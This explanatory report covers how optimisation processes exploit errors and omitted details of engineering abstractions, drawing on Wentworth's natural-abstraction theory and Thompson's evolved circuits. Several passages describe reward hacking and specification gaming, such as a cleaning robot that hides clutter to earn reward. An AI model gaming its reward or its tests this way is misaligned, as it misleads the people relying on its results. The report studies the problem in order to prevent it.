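# When learned systems exploit the errors of simplified models, and how to keep them within the intended abstraction

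## What the question is and the terms it needs

Engineers design with simplified descriptions of the things they build. A resistor, the part that limits current in a circuit, contains a vast number of atoms, but a circuit designer describes it with one equation, V = IR, where V is the voltage across the part, I is the current through it, and R is a fixed resistance. The equation is always slightly wrong and occasionally very wrong, for instance when the current is high enough to burn the part. Human designers mostly avoid such conditions out of training and habit, but automatic design methods have no such habits. A program that tries a million circuits and keeps the one with the best score may choose one for which the equation fails, and that failure may be why it scored best. The same problem arises with robots trained in simulated worlds and software agents trained in simulated offices.

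A reader raised this question in the comments on John Wentworth's *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* (2021), a post about a research project in AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend). Wentworth hypothesises that most of the high-level concepts people use, such as "tree" or "car", reflect how the physical world is organised. On this view, a short summary of a tree or a car holds everything about it that matters far away, so very different AI systems should arrive at roughly the concepts people already have. The reader wondered about the exceptions. They expected an electronic circuit evolved in a high-fidelity simulation to exploit the edge cases where V = IR is wrong, and asked how much of the work would lie in "inducing models to play nice with abstraction". A reply was hopeful that people who understood abstraction well could detect the violations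 and deal with them.

The question matters because the hypothesis is about what usually happens, while a search returns the best-scoring candidate out of many, which can be very unusual. V = IR can hold for nearly every circuit a person would draw and still fail for the one the search returns.

### Abstraction, search and search pressure

In Wentworth's description of everyday practice, abstraction usually means summarising whatever information about one chunk of the world is relevant far away from it. For example, a mechanic predicting what the rest of a gearbox will do needs a gear's angle of rotation but can ignore its atoms. In this report, an abstraction is any simplified description that keeps a few of a system's variables, and its omitted details are the variables and effects it leaves out. For V = IR, these include the resistor's temperature, its age, and the magnetic field of the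 transformer next to it. An abstraction predicts well enough to be useful only under certain conditions, which are often unwritten. Wentworth makes the modest and reasonable claim that something like this must be true "pretty often" for science to work. The next section gives the formal account.

Search, here, covers any procedure that tries candidates and keeps the better ones. Three kinds will come up again and again.

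- Evolution starts from a population of candidate designs, scores each one, and copies the best with small random changes. After enough rounds the population contains designs that score well, and nobody needs to know why they do.
- Gradient descent applies where a list of numbers describes the candidate, as with the connection strengths in a neural network. The procedure calculates which way to nudge each number so that the score improves, nudges them all slightly, and repeats.
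- Reinforcement learning trains an agent, a program that takes actions, by trial and error against a numerical reward. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, give the example of a home-cleaning robot that earns reward as it brings a mug closer to the sink and loses reward if it breaks the mug.

*Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* describes a program trained by reinforcement learning to play Pac-Man as two algorithms. The inner algorithm takes in pixels and outputs moves. The outer algorithm, probably some form of gradient descent, edits the inner one so that it tends to improve. The essay compares this to natural selection, which edited the algorithm that the human brain runs. In both cases, the editing depends on results. A change that raises the Pac-Man program's score tends to stay, whether it does so through good play or through a bug in the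 game.

Search pressure is how strongly a search selects for a high score. One can measure it by the number of candidates, the number of steps, or the distance between the starting point and the final design. Suppose that one possible design in 100,000 gets a very high score purely because the model is wrong about it. An engineer who tries a dozen designs at random has about a 0.01% chance of meeting one. A program that tries a million has a chance of 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^1,000,000, or about 99.995%, and it will keep that design over designs the model scores correctly because the false score is higher. Real searches build on whatever scored well in the last round instead of drawing at random, so they can reach the faulty region much sooner if scores rise gradually towards it.

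### A wrong model and an incomplete one

What happens next depends on whether the design still scores high once it is built. Two invented examples with an ordinary 100-ohm, quarter-watt resistor can illustrate both outcomes.

Suppose a team wants to warm a small chamber as quickly as possible, using that one resistor and an adjustable supply. They run the search in a simulator, a hand-written program that computes how the circuit will behave. Their simulator applies V = IR at any current. More current means more heat, so the search raises the current to the supply's limit of 1 ampere. The simulator reports 100 volts across the resistor, 100 watts of heat and a high score. In the real circuit, the resistor is dissipating 400 times its rated power. It burns out almost at once, the current stops, and the chamber stays cold. This is an example of error exploitation, in which a candidate scores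 well in a model because the model is wrong, and so fails in the real system.

Another team has the same resistor and wants a lamp to come on some seconds after the power is switched on. A capacitor would usually provide the delay, but the team has none. This team runs its search on real components. The winning circuit holds a steady 50 milliamperes through the resistor, which gives 5.00 volts and exactly the rated quarter of a watt. Over the next several seconds the resistor warms by about 80 degrees. Its resistance rises by 0.01% per degree, a common figure for cheap parts, so it reaches 100.8 ohms and the voltage rises to 5.04. A second component, which switches whenever its input passes 5.03 volts, then lights the lamp. The timer works even though, in the team's own circuit diagram, the resistance is a constant 100 ohms, which would keep the voltage at 5.00 and the lamp dark.

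This is omitted-mechanism use, in which the result works in the real system through effects that the designers' abstraction leaves out. It may stop working when those effects change. Engineers routinely use temperature effects on purpose, for example in circuits with thermistors, which are resistors made to change with temperature. But an engineer who uses a thermistor has a description that includes temperature, whereas the team with the timer has no such description and may not know that it needs one.

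The timer also illustrates a concern that the reader added to the question in 2021. A common reason to trust abstractions is that chaos scrambles small details before they can affect anything far away. The reader worried that abstractions are sometimes wrong in stable states, or in states that something can hold stable, where this scrambling doesn't help. In the resistor, the motion of any single atom is lost almost immediately, but the temperature builds up over seconds and lasts long enough for a circuit to use it.

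The reader's own scenario, on the most natural reading, is closer to the timer than to the burnt heater. In a high-fidelity simulation, the scoring model presumably includes the ways real resistors depart from V = IR. A circuit that relies on those departures would then work when built, and the failure would be in the engineers' description of it. The scoring model and the description people reason with are easy to confuse because they often share the same equation. Errors in the scoring model make error exploitation possible, while gaps in the description people reason with make omitted-mechanism use possible, even when the scoring is perfect. The best-known example of omitted-mechanism use, a circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved on a physical chip, came from a search that scored candidates on real hardware and so had no simulator errors to exploit.

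A simulator can include a real effect but get its size wrong. A timer designed with the wrong temperature coefficient might light its lamp a minute late, or only on hot days. Such cases belong partly to both categories, and measuring the coefficient is more useful than arguing over the label.

### A badly chosen objective is a different fault

People often call all of this reward hacking, meaning that a trained system collects a reward without doing what the reward was for. Dharna and colleagues make finer distinctions. One of their categories covers systems that game the training signal with a solution that meets the letter of the task but does not solve it as desired. Another covers systems that break the intended constraints of the training environment and so do things their developers had thought impossible. Their example of a poor objective is the cleaning robot. Its owner wants everything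 put where it belongs, but the robot is rewarded for reducing visible clutter, so it could learn to push things into the wrong cabinets and under the tables. This can happen without an error in any model of the world.

The resistor can go wrong in this way too. If the heater's score is the reading of a thermometer in the chamber, a search that can also choose where the parts go could place the resistor against the thermometer, which would then read warm while the chamber stayed cold. A perfect simulator would predict this correctly, so more accurate physics won't fix it. The team has to change the score, for example to the average temperature at several points.

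Error exploitation and omitted-mechanism use belong on the environment side of the line, with the broken constraints. But the line is not sharp, and Dharna and colleagues call their own categories "somewhat overlapping". In the burnt heater example, one engineer might repair the simulator so that a resistor above its rating fails there as it does on the bench. Another might leave the simulator alone and change the score to heavily penalize any design that puts more than a quarter of a watt through the part. Either change stops the search from returning that design, but the first engineer will say that the model was wrong, and the second that the objective was incomplete. The second engineer's view is reasonable if the simulator's manual states that its resistors are valid only up to a quarter of a watt, because the simulator was then correct within its stated limits and the score should have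 ruled out designs that exceed them.

The same failure can therefore count as a fault in the score or in the simulator, depending on where people choose to fix it. Adding a penalty to the score takes one line of code, while modeling a burning resistor accurately takes much more work. But the penalty applies only to that score, so the simulator's error will still be there when someone uses it for another task with a different score.

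The 26 accounts that Dharna and colleagues collected, from the work of more than 100 researchers, are good evidence that such things happen to competent people. The collection mostly excludes tests staged to provoke bad behaviour, and the researchers were generally trying to do something else when the surprise came. The accounts don't show how often this happens, because people remember and record the runs that astonished them, not the ones where the simulator caused no problems.

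Surprise alone doesn't show that anything has gone wrong. In 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, made a brilliant move against the champion Lee Sedol. In an interview that Dharna and colleagues quote, David Silver of the AlphaGo team recalls that the move was so odd that Go players thought the operator might have made a mistake. A computer can represent Go exactly, unlike the heater, because the rules are the whole game and there is no heat or friction to leave out. A move that wins in the computer therefore also wins on the board. AlphaGo's move broke only human habits of play. When a design for a physical machine looks just as odd, people can't tell from the score alone whether it is brilliant or will fail as the burnt resistor did.

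### Why it matters when the score is good

When a learned system exploits errors in a simplified model, its score does not apply to any real machine. Someone will discover this in a bench test or, if they skip the test, later and with worse consequences.

Omitted-mechanism use is harder to object to, because the device works. Biological evolution presumably isn't confined to any abstraction either, and its products are impressive. But a device that relies on an omitted mechanism can fail when conditions change. In an unheated garage at freezing point, the timer's resistor still warms by 80 degrees, but from 0 instead of 25, so its resistance peaks at about 100.55 ohms. The voltage stops just short of 5.03 volts, and the lamp never comes on. A small fan could cause the same failure, as could a replacement resistor from another manufacturer, also labelled 100 ohms, if its resistance fell as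 it warmed. Whether this fragility matters depends on where the timer is used. It may never matter for a single unit in a temperature-controlled laboratory, but a car maker that installs 100,000 of them will get complaints in the first cold week.

The team could tolerate the timer's fragility if they could predict when it will fail, but the variable that determines this is missing from their description. They can test at the temperatures they think of, but the circuit diagram gives them no reason to vary temperature rather than humidity or the age of the battery. To fix this, they have to find the mechanism and add it to the description, after which the timer is an ordinary thermistor circuit with a slightly unusual design. They can often do this, but the automatic search was supposed to save them that work.

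The largest loss is probably the reasoning that made the circuit understandable. V = IR lets an engineer swap one 100-ohm resistor for another, or put two working circuits in the same box and expect both to keep working. Neither step is safe with the timer, because heat from a neighbouring part on the same board alters the time at which the lamp lights. People often argue for safety in the same way, claiming that a system cannot do something because it has no component or permission that would let it. Such a claim is only as reliable as the description of the system it is based on, since the timer works despite having no component for measuring time.

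## Stating an abstraction and the conditions under which it holds

Engineers can make a description more reliable by writing down where it stops working. The whole statement usually fits on an index card with five entries:

1. the variables kept
2. the rule that links them
3. the omitted details
4. the validity conditions, under which the rule predicts well enough for its purpose even though those details are missing
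5. a measurable sign that one of the conditions has failed

Textbooks usually give only the variables and the rule. A search program can't fill in the last three entries from experience, so the card needs to include them too.

### A resistor

For a common quarter-watt, 1-megaohm (million-ohm) resistor, the stated abstraction includes voltage and current, relates them by V = IR, and omits everything else about the part. Most of its errors come from omitting heat, electrical breakdown and stray capacitance.

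Heat sets the quarter-watt limit that the burnt heater exceeded. Breakdown happens when the voltage is high enough to drive a spark across the resistor or through its coating, and makers commonly set the limit for this size at around 250 volts. The resistance determines which limit is reached first. A 100-ohm resistor reaches a quarter of a watt at only 5 volts, so it reaches the power limit first. A 1-megaohm resistor would need 500 volts to reach the same power, so it passes the voltage limit while still cool, and a simulator that checked only the power would accept a design that sparks.

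Capacitance is less obvious. Any two pieces of metal near each other can store a little charge, including the two ends of a resistor. The part therefore behaves as if someone had connected a tiny capacitor, of perhaps 0.2 picofarads, alongside it. A steady current can't pass through a capacitor, but an alternating current can, and it passes more easily the faster it alternates. At a frequency of

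f = 1/(2πRC) = 1/(2π × 10⁶ Ω × 0.2 × 10⁻¹² F) ≈ 800 kHz

the stray capacitor carries as much current as the resistor does. The total is then 1.41 times what V = IR predicts (not twice, because the two currents peak at different moments). At 8 MHz it is about ten times the prediction. For a 100-ohm resistor with the same capacitance, the frequency would be about 8 GHz, and the inductance of the wire leads would spoil the rule sooner.

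The 800 kHz figure is a convenient marker, but the rule begins to fail well below it. The rule gives the size of the current to within 1% only up to about 110 kHz, and the timing of its peaks to within one degree (1/360 of a cycle) only up to about 14 kHz. A validity condition therefore needs to include a tolerance, chosen according to what the rule will be used for.

Even stating a tolerance may not be enough when a search process designs the circuit. The improvised timer relied on a 0.8% rise in resistance, so an engineer using a 1% tolerance would have judged V = IR valid throughout. An accuracy of 1% for V = IR is safe only if nothing else in the circuit responds to smaller differences.

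### A logic gate

Digital designers keep small voltage errors from building up along a chain of logic gates. A logic gate is a small circuit that takes in 0s and 1s and puts out a 0 or a 1. This description omits the exact voltages. In 5-volt TTL, an older and widely used family of chips, an input below 0.8 volts counts as 0 and an input above 2.0 volts counts as 1. The range between them is forbidden, and the maker doesn't guarantee the output for inputs there. Outputs have stricter limits of 0.4 volts or less for a 0 and 2.4 volts or more for a 1. A signal can therefore pick up 0.4 volts of noise on its way to the next gate and still count as the same digit, and that gate sends out a clean level again.

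Wentworth's *Public Static* (2020), a summary of his theory of abstraction, uses a logic gate as one example. He notes that 0.01 and 0.02 volts both count as zero, and that in rare cases noise in the wires produces a wrong output.

Gates also need time to switch. An output changing from 0 to 1 crosses the forbidden range, so designers use a clock, a regular pulse that sets when storage elements read their inputs. Suppose a signal takes up to 80 nanoseconds to get from one storage element to the next, and the receiving element needs a steady input for 20 nanoseconds before the clock edge. The clock edges must then be at least 100 nanoseconds apart, which allows 10 million per second. At 12 million, some elements will read signals that are still changing. Errors that come and go with the temperature or supply voltage are a typical sign of this, because both affect the delays. A search that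 doesn't have to respect the clock or the voltage ranges can use the same gates as analogue parts, and some circuits evolved on real hardware have used them this way.

### A simulator that moves in steps

A simulator of moving bodies usually advances in time steps. At each step, it multiplies a body's speed by the length of the step and adds the result to the body's position. The simulator's card omits whatever happens between steps.

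Suppose the program takes 60 steps a second, and a pellet flies at 10 metres per second towards a wall 5 centimetres thick. The pellet moves about 17 centimetres per step, so it can be in front of the wall at one step and behind it at the next. A program that checks for contact only at the steps will then miss the collision. To prevent this, the pellet must move less than the wall's thickness in each step, which requires either a speed below 3 metres per second or more than 200 steps a second.

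Errors in simulating vibration can be less visible. Suppose a program that takes 100 steps a second simulates a weight on a spring that swings back and forth every 0.63 seconds. Even with 63 steps per swing, the simplest updating rule, which works out both the new position and the new speed from the old values, multiplies the energy of the swing by 1 + (ωΔt)² at each step. Here Δt is the length of the step, 0.01 seconds, and ω is 2π divided by the time of one swing, or about 10 per second. The energy therefore grows by 1% a step and reaches 2.7 times its original value after one second, although nothing is supplying energy. A search for high-jumping robots would favour any robot that contained such a spring. An engineer can catch the fault by tracking the total energy, or by halving the step and running the program again. With the half step, the energy grows by a factor of 1.65 over the same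 second, and a result that depends this much on the step length can't be right.

| | Keeps | Rule | Omits | Holds while | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MΩ resistor | voltage, current | V = IR | heat, breakdown, capacitance | below 0.25 W, 250 V and, for 1% accuracy, 110 kHz | hot part; sudden current; current peaks before voltage |
| TTL gate | 0 or 1 on each wire | table of outputs for each input | exact voltages, delays | inputs outside 0.8–2.0 V and steady before the clock edge | mid-range voltage at the edge; errors that vary with temperature |
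| Stepping simulator | position and speed at each step | add speed × step to position | motion between steps | movement per step is small beside the thinnest obstacle, and steps are short beside the fastest vibration | energy from nowhere; result changes with half the step |

### Why a short summary can be enough

A card records where an abstraction holds, but not why so few variables can be enough. Wentworth's explanation starts with a loose definition, in which an abstract model throws away information from a detailed one but can still answer some set of questions. He points out that this definition is too broad, because anything is a map of anything if one asks only the questions it can answer. He therefore limits the questions to those about things that are far away.

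Let X be the details of one part of a system, such as the exact voltages in a block of circuitry. Let f(X) be a summary of them, such as the digits they represent, and let Y be anything far away. The summary is an abstraction if

P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X))

which means that someone who already knows the summary gains nothing from the details when predicting Y. An equivalent statement is that the details of distant parts are independent of each other once their summaries are known. An engineer who knows the digits in two distant blocks of a chip can't use the exact voltages in one to improve a guess about the exact voltages in the other. "Far away" here means that many noisy variables lie in between. Wentworth puts the distance at a few microns for voltages in a processor's arithmetic unit. Closer than that, the equation promises nothing.

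The equation is about prediction, but a designer also changes the system. Wentworth therefore considers a stronger requirement, that the summary should still predict correctly after someone sets the details to any values. Software can meet this requirement, since a sorting function can work in any way internally as long as it returns a sorted list. He thinks the requirement is too strong for much of the physical world. For example, we don't expect the equations of fluid flow to hold when all the molecules in a small region are in one corner of it. He suggests a weaker requirement, that the summary should predict correctly when the details are drawn from the states compatible with it, almost all of which are ordinary.

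A search instead chooses details that score well. Air never gathers in one corner of a box by itself, but a search that can set the positions of the molecules will put them there if that scores well. This is probably the biggest gap in Wentworth's account when applied to exploitation. The account could be extended to cover searches, because he allows the details to come from an entirely different distribution that reflects the machine that sets them. For a search, that distribution would depend on the score, and someone would have to work out for each search whether the summary still predicts.

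*Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023), a long and mostly sympathetic critique, raises a difficulty with the first entry on the card, which is that all of Wentworth's definitions up to then depended on how one divides the system into variables. Its example is two particles on a line, either both to the right of some point or both to the left of it. The position of one carries information about the position of the other. If one instead describes the pair by its midpoint and the distance between the particles, the shared information can vanish. Voltage and current seem the obvious variables for a resistor, perhaps because people have instruments that measure them, but no theorem shows that they are the right ones.

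*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025), a newer version of the theory, concerns two agents who agree in all their predictions about an environment but explain it with different hidden variables. The paper gives conditions that guarantee a translation from one agent's variables to the other's. That would help someone who wants to know whether an AI system's "tree" is the same as theirs. It helps less with error exploitation, which starts where a model's predictions stop matching the real system's behavior.

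### The Telephone Theorem

Wentworth's main result about distance, *The Telephone Theorem* (2021), treats the physical world as a long game of telephone, the children's game in which players whisper a message down a line. For example, information about a toaster's temperature reaches a thermometer across the room through many layers of air, and each layer responds only to the one before.

Call the original message M₁ and the later versions M₂, M₃ and so on. The information that Mₙ carries about M₁ can only shrink or stay the same as n grows, because no player has any other access to the original. It also can't fall below zero. A quantity that keeps shrinking but has a floor must level off, so far enough down the line each whisper loses almost nothing:

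P(M₁ | Mₙ) = P(M₁ | Mₙ₊₁) in the limit as n → ∞

In a long game of telephone, a player far down the line can guess the original message about as well as the next player can. Whatever they still know about it must come from something the players pass on almost perfectly, such as the message's length. Wentworth calls such a preserved quantity a deterministic constraint. In a sealed box of gas, collisions soon scramble the path of every molecule, but the energy, the number of molecules and the volume stay the same. Physicists use these quantities to describe the gas.

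The word "deterministic" needs care, as an example from Wentworth shows. Someone cuts two strings to match the length of a first string, with a small random error in each, and throws the first away. They then cut two strings to match each of those, and so on. Although no string exactly equals its parent, the average length changes less with each generation because the errors increasingly cancel. Even after endless copying, the strings hold as much information about the original length as a single measurement with one cut's worth of error.

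In *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions*, the appendix to their critique, Chan and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't show that the surviving information is small, since it applies equally to a chain that loses nothing. Wentworth had cited the theorem in support of small summaries, and he later conceded that he had claimed too much. Chan and colleagues add that the equality may hold only in the limit and not at any finite step, as with the strings. A reviewer on Wentworth's own page summarized the mathematics, uncharitably by their own admission, as the near-tautology that one can't keep losing information forever.

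If an abstraction's constraint is only ever approximate, a detector needs a tolerance, and a circuit like the timer can work within that tolerance. This matters for the hopeful reply to the question about evolved circuits, which was based on the idea that abstractions are basically deterministic constraints, so people can see when one breaks.

### Does noise protect an abstraction from a search?

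The same ideas suggest that a search should be unable to exploit most omitted details. Nobody in the comments under Wentworth's project post wrote the argument out in full, but a careful version would go like this:

1. Physical influence is local, so a detail can affect a distant part only through everything in between.
2. Noise enters at every stage, and chaos magnifies it, so whatever the stages don't preserve almost perfectly is lost.
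3. The variables in the engineers' description include everything that survives.
4. The score depends only on things far away from the omitted details.

If all four conditions are true, two candidates that differ only in omitted details have the same chance of any given score, so the search can't select for those details. It may keep a candidate that scored well by luck, but that candidate is no more likely than the other to score well again. This is true whether the search tries a dozen candidates or a million, which is an advantage over most other protections, since they weaken as search pressure rises. The argument is valid, so it can fail only if one of the four conditions is false.

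According to Chan and colleagues, Wentworth expects most information to disappear with distance because of locality, noise and chaos. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) explains that in a chaotic system, tiny changes can make a very large difference later. If every collision between billiard balls multiplied an error in direction by ten, an error of a millionth of a radian would grow to a full radian after six collisions, making the player's aim no better than random. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) concludes that chaos makes some predictions impossible even for an arbitrarily intelligent system.

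A search, however, doesn't have to predict anything. It tries a shot and keeps it if the ball goes in. This doesn't help on a real table, because nobody can repeat the shot to a millionth of a radian. But many simulators contain no noise, so the same shot gives exactly the same result every time. A search in such a simulator can find a six-collision shot that always works there but almost never works on a real table. The missing noise is the model's error, and chaos gives the search a huge variety of outcomes to choose from.

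The Telephone Theorem does not address the reader's worry about states that last, because it allows some information to survive. Wentworth says that if he found another constraint on the gas, he might add it to the list of variables. But people chose the variables in V = IR for convenience, and noise will not remove information about the temperature and age they left out.

Feedback can also hold a system in a state that it would otherwise leave at once. An inverter is a gate that turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. If someone connects its output back to its input through a large resistor, it can't rest at either digit, because the output always pulls the input toward the opposite one. In common types of chip, the voltage settles about halfway, inside the forbidden range, and the feedback pushes it back when noise disturbs it. At that voltage the gate works outside the digital abstraction, as an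 amplifier for small signals. Engineers use this arrangement in the quartz oscillators that supply many digital chips with the clock pulses that keep their other gates within the abstraction.

**Short distances.** Everything Wentworth proves concerns parts that are far apart, and the Telephone Theorem concerns parts that are infinitely far apart. Chan and colleagues object that useful abstractions apply at shorter distances. A gear's speed matters to someone a few feet away, but information about it is lost by the time it reaches another galaxy. At ordinary distances, some of the details the engineers omitted may survive along with those they kept. If each layer passes on 90% of the information about a detail, 59% is left after five layers and 0.5% after 50.

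A search that controls the layout of a circuit can put a sensitive component right beside the detail it uses, and it needs to do so only once. In the timer, one component turned a slight rise in voltage into an ordinary on-or-off signal. Wires and gates are built to carry such signals faithfully, so the signal could then have crossed a building without loss. The premise that the score is far from the omitted details therefore doesn't help, however far away the lamp is.

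Another reader of Wentworth's post suspected that systems shaped by optimisation would need a separate account, since they allow "conspiracies" in which many factors work together. A simple calculation supports this. Suppose 10,000 wires each leak one microvolt into a shared line. If the signs are random, the leaks mostly cancel and leave about 100 microvolts. If a search has arranged the wires so that all the leaks have the same sign, the total is 10,000 microvolts, although each wire still leaks only one. Wentworth's strings behave similarly, because the average of many unreliable copies is reliable.

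Selection can even link parts that have no influence on each other. Suppose a circuit has two amplifiers at opposite ends of a board, each with a gain 1% too high or 1% too low, which is within its specification, and the search rewards an accurate total gain. The two errors are unrelated in randomly assembled circuits but always opposite in the circuits the search keeps, so you can work out one error by measuring the other. This breaks the independence that Wentworth's definition requires. Adding noise between the amplifiers would not restore it, because the link came from scoring them together and no signal passed between them. If a technician later replaces one amplifier with another of the same type, there is an even chance that the total gain will be off by 2%, though both amplifiers still pass every test on their data sheets.

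## Circuits evolved on real hardware

Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex evolved his circuit on a physical chip in the mid-1990s and reported the experiment in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*. He deliberately set aside the engineers' usual description of the chip. Designers use clocks and separate modules so that they can follow what a circuit is doing, and Thompson wanted to see what a search would find without them.

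### Telling two tones apart without a clock

Thompson used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that the user rewires by loading a string of 0s and 1s into its memory. His chip, the Xilinx XC6216, has a grid of 64 × 64 cells. Each cell can act as any two-input logic gate and can exchange signals with its four neighbours. The search used a 10 × 10 corner of the grid, with one fixed input and one fixed output. Each cell takes 18 bits, so 1,800 bits describe a whole circuit, and there are about 10^542 possible strings. None of them can damage the chip, because its internal connections all run one way, so Thompson didn't have to exclude any.

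The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, holding its output at a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. The tones were square waves, which jump back and forth between two voltages. The task would be trivial for a designer who could time the jumps with a clock, or with a resistor and a capacitor, but Thompson allowed neither. A cell passes on a signal in less than 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a million nanoseconds, so the circuit had to measure long intervals with parts that react almost instantly, which many people thought was impossible.

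The search began with 50 random strings. In each generation it kept the best string unchanged and made 49 new ones by recombining existing strings, with a preference for high scorers, and flipping two or three bits in each. To score a string, the equipment loaded it into the chip, played five half-second bursts each of a 1 kHz tone and a 10 kHz tone in random order, and measured the average output voltage during each burst. The score was the absolute difference between the two tones' averages, so either tone could give the higher voltage.

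In earlier attempts, which failed, Thompson had recorded only whether the output was above or below the logic threshold, the voltage that separates a 1 from a 0. Suppose a circuit averages 2.6 volts on one tone and 2.5 on the other. A score based on average voltage would rate it slightly above a circuit that ignores its input, and the search can build on that difference. With a threshold of 2 volts, the two circuits would score the same. Because the threshold score reflected only differences that appear in the digital description, the search could not select among slight analogue effects, and in this case it had no way to begin.

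The voltage score also had a flaw unrelated to the physics of the chip. A useless circuit that just copies its input to its output should score zero, because its output is high half the time on either tone. But the measuring equipment responded slightly differently to the two frequencies, so copying earned a small positive score and searches got stuck on such circuits. Thompson fixed this by giving the two averages weights that differ by 0.7%.

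The best of the 50 random circuits put out a constant 5 volts whatever the input, and scored above zero only because of noise. By generation 220, the best circuit was copying its input, with an added ripple too fast for the chip's gates to produce by switching between 0 and 1. At generation 2,550, the output differed between the tones, but Thompson wrote that its waveforms would have seemed "utterly absurd to a digital designer". The output was clean by about generation 4,100, and he saw no further change when he continued the search to generation 5,000. The search ran 250,000 trials at five seconds each, which accounts for most of the two to three weeks that the experiment took.

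The general explanation for the strange waveforms is that arbitrary wiring with many feedback loops can hold gates between 0 and 1, as with the inverter whose output feeds back into its input. Digital designers avoid such wiring because it makes the digital description false, but Thompson's score did not penalise it.

### What the finished circuit relied on

Thompson first traced every path through the wires and cells that could lead to the output. Only about half of the connected cells and wires lay on such a path. He then ran a program that picked a cell at random, clamped its output to a constant 0 or 1, and scored the circuit again. If the score fell, the program released the cell; otherwise it left the clamp in place. Some cells had too little influence for the program to detect, so Thompson checked them by watching an oscilloscope for minutes at a time. He could clamp all but 32 of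 the 100 cells without affecting the circuit's behaviour.

Several cells that Thompson couldn't clamp without affecting the circuit had no connecting path to the output. Clamping one of those in the top-left corner had a small effect, adding unwanted pulses to the output or slightly delaying its response when the tone changed. Clamping one cell near the bottom right badly degraded the circuit, even though that cell's own output went to none of its neighbours. Two active connections did run through the cell on their way elsewhere. They are an obvious place to look for the interaction, but he didn't establish that it happens there.

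These unconnected cells are the best evidence that the tone circuit uses a mechanism missing from its diagram. According to the diagram, clamping them should make no difference, but it did. Slow timing alone would not prove that such a mechanism exists. *The ‘Evolvable Motherboard’* (Layzell, 1998) describes an oscillator that Thompson had evolved earlier in a simulation of 100 logic gates, each with a delay of about a nanosecond. It ran at 4 kHz by combining two fast oscillations of almost the same frequency, whose difference produced a slow beat. The simulator included the gate delays, so the oscillator needed nothing that the simulator left out.

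The circuit's behavior also depended on temperature. During the search, the chip's case had stayed within 5 degrees of 31.2 °C. At 31.2 °C, the finished circuit gave a steady 5 volts for anything above 4.5 kHz and a steady 0 volts for anything below 1.6 kHz, which left a comfortable margin for both the 10 kHz and 1 kHz tones. Thompson then warmed the chip to 43.0 °C with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows on a cool evening. Both changes shifted the frequencies at which the output switched. The output was still correct most of the time at both temperatures, but it occasionally dropped to 0 volts briefly for the 10 kHz tone when the chip was hot, and occasionally jumped to 5 volts for the 1 kHz tone when it was cold.

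Thompson also tested whether the circuit depended on the piece of silicon where it had evolved, since no two pieces have exactly the same delays and capacitances. He loaded the final population into a different 10 × 10 region of the same chip, and the best circuit's score fell by about 7%. If its errors were full swings between 0 and 5 volts, the output was wrong about 3.5% of the time on both tones, or 7% of the time on one. Another member of the population, unchanged, came within 0.1% of a perfect score in the new region, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. When he moved the new population back to the original region, its best circuit also scored lower, but another member worked perfectly there.

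These findings are measurements, but the mechanism behind them is conjecture, and Thompson presented it that way. He thought the unconnected cells probably affected only their immediate neighbours, and listed two possible routes. One was the power-supply wiring, through which a cell that draws more current can slightly lower the voltage of the cells around it. The other was electromagnetic coupling, in which a changing signal in one wire induces a voltage in a wire beside it. He also inferred that the final circuit works in an analogue way internally. He relied on the waveforms of earlier generations for this, because the final output is a clean digital signal and test equipment can't reach the individual cells of such a chip. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, later attributed the timing to a subtle analogue property, "possibly parasitic capacitance" (stray capacitance,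 of the kind found in a resistor).

### How retellings changed the result

Damn Interesting (2007), a website of true stories for a general audience, gets the outline of the experiment right. However, it says that disabling any one of five unconnected cells destroyed the chip's ability to tell the tones apart. Thompson reports damage that severe for only one cell, and slight faults for those in the top-left corner. The website also names magnetic fields as the most likely cause, whereas Thompson mentions electromagnetic coupling and the power wiring only as possibilities.

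Its claim that the circuit "did not work reliably" on other chips of the same type also goes beyond Thompson's paper. Thompson suspected this, but the paper reports only the move within one chip. Layzell, who worked in the same department, exaggerated the result before journalists did, writing in 1998 that the circuit had "failed to work" when moved to another chip or another area of the same chip. The move to another area caused only a 7% loss, which is hardly a failure.

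The corrections show that the circuit was less fragile than its reputation suggests, but they don't change the main finding. An engineer with the exact diagram would still have wrongly predicted that the unconnected cells could be clamped safely. Thompson's circuit got slightly worse as conditions moved away from those it evolved under, whereas the popular account misleadingly suggests that such circuits work perfectly or not at all. A brief check could easily miss an occasional wrong pulse.

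### The evolved radio

Paul Layzell built a board with a matrix of electronic switches that let a search connect individual transistors in almost any arrangement. Bird and Layzell describe his attempt to use it to find a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls 25,000 times a second. The search could use ten transistors and no capacitors. An ordinary oscillator gets its timing from a capacitor that charges and discharges through a resistor. Large capacitors are hard to fit on a chip, so a design without them would have been useful.

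Transistors wired at random almost never oscillate. When Layzell rewarded only oscillation, the search had nothing to improve, so he also rewarded a strong output of any kind, including noise. The score was

a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)

where a is the strength of the output, f its average frequency, f_target the 25 kHz target, and k a constant. The ratio of the lowest to the highest measured frequency rewards steadiness. If the average frequency was 60 Hz or less, the candidate received only a. Layzell added this cut-off so that the 50 Hz hum of the British mains supply would not count as oscillation. The equipment took 20 samples, 100 microseconds apart, so each verdict rested on 2 milliseconds of output, or 50 cycles at the target frequency.

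Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target. Some other circuits also scored highly, but an oscilloscope showed that their output was only 10 to 50 millivolts and fluctuated rapidly in frequency. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio signals from nearby computers, and that the signals were steady enough over 2 milliseconds to earn a good score. The circuit board's metal tracks served as an aerial and led to an open switch. A circuit diagram shows an open switch as a gap, but a real one has a very high resistance, as the input of a radio receiver should. Holding a hand near one of these circuits could raise its output voltage.

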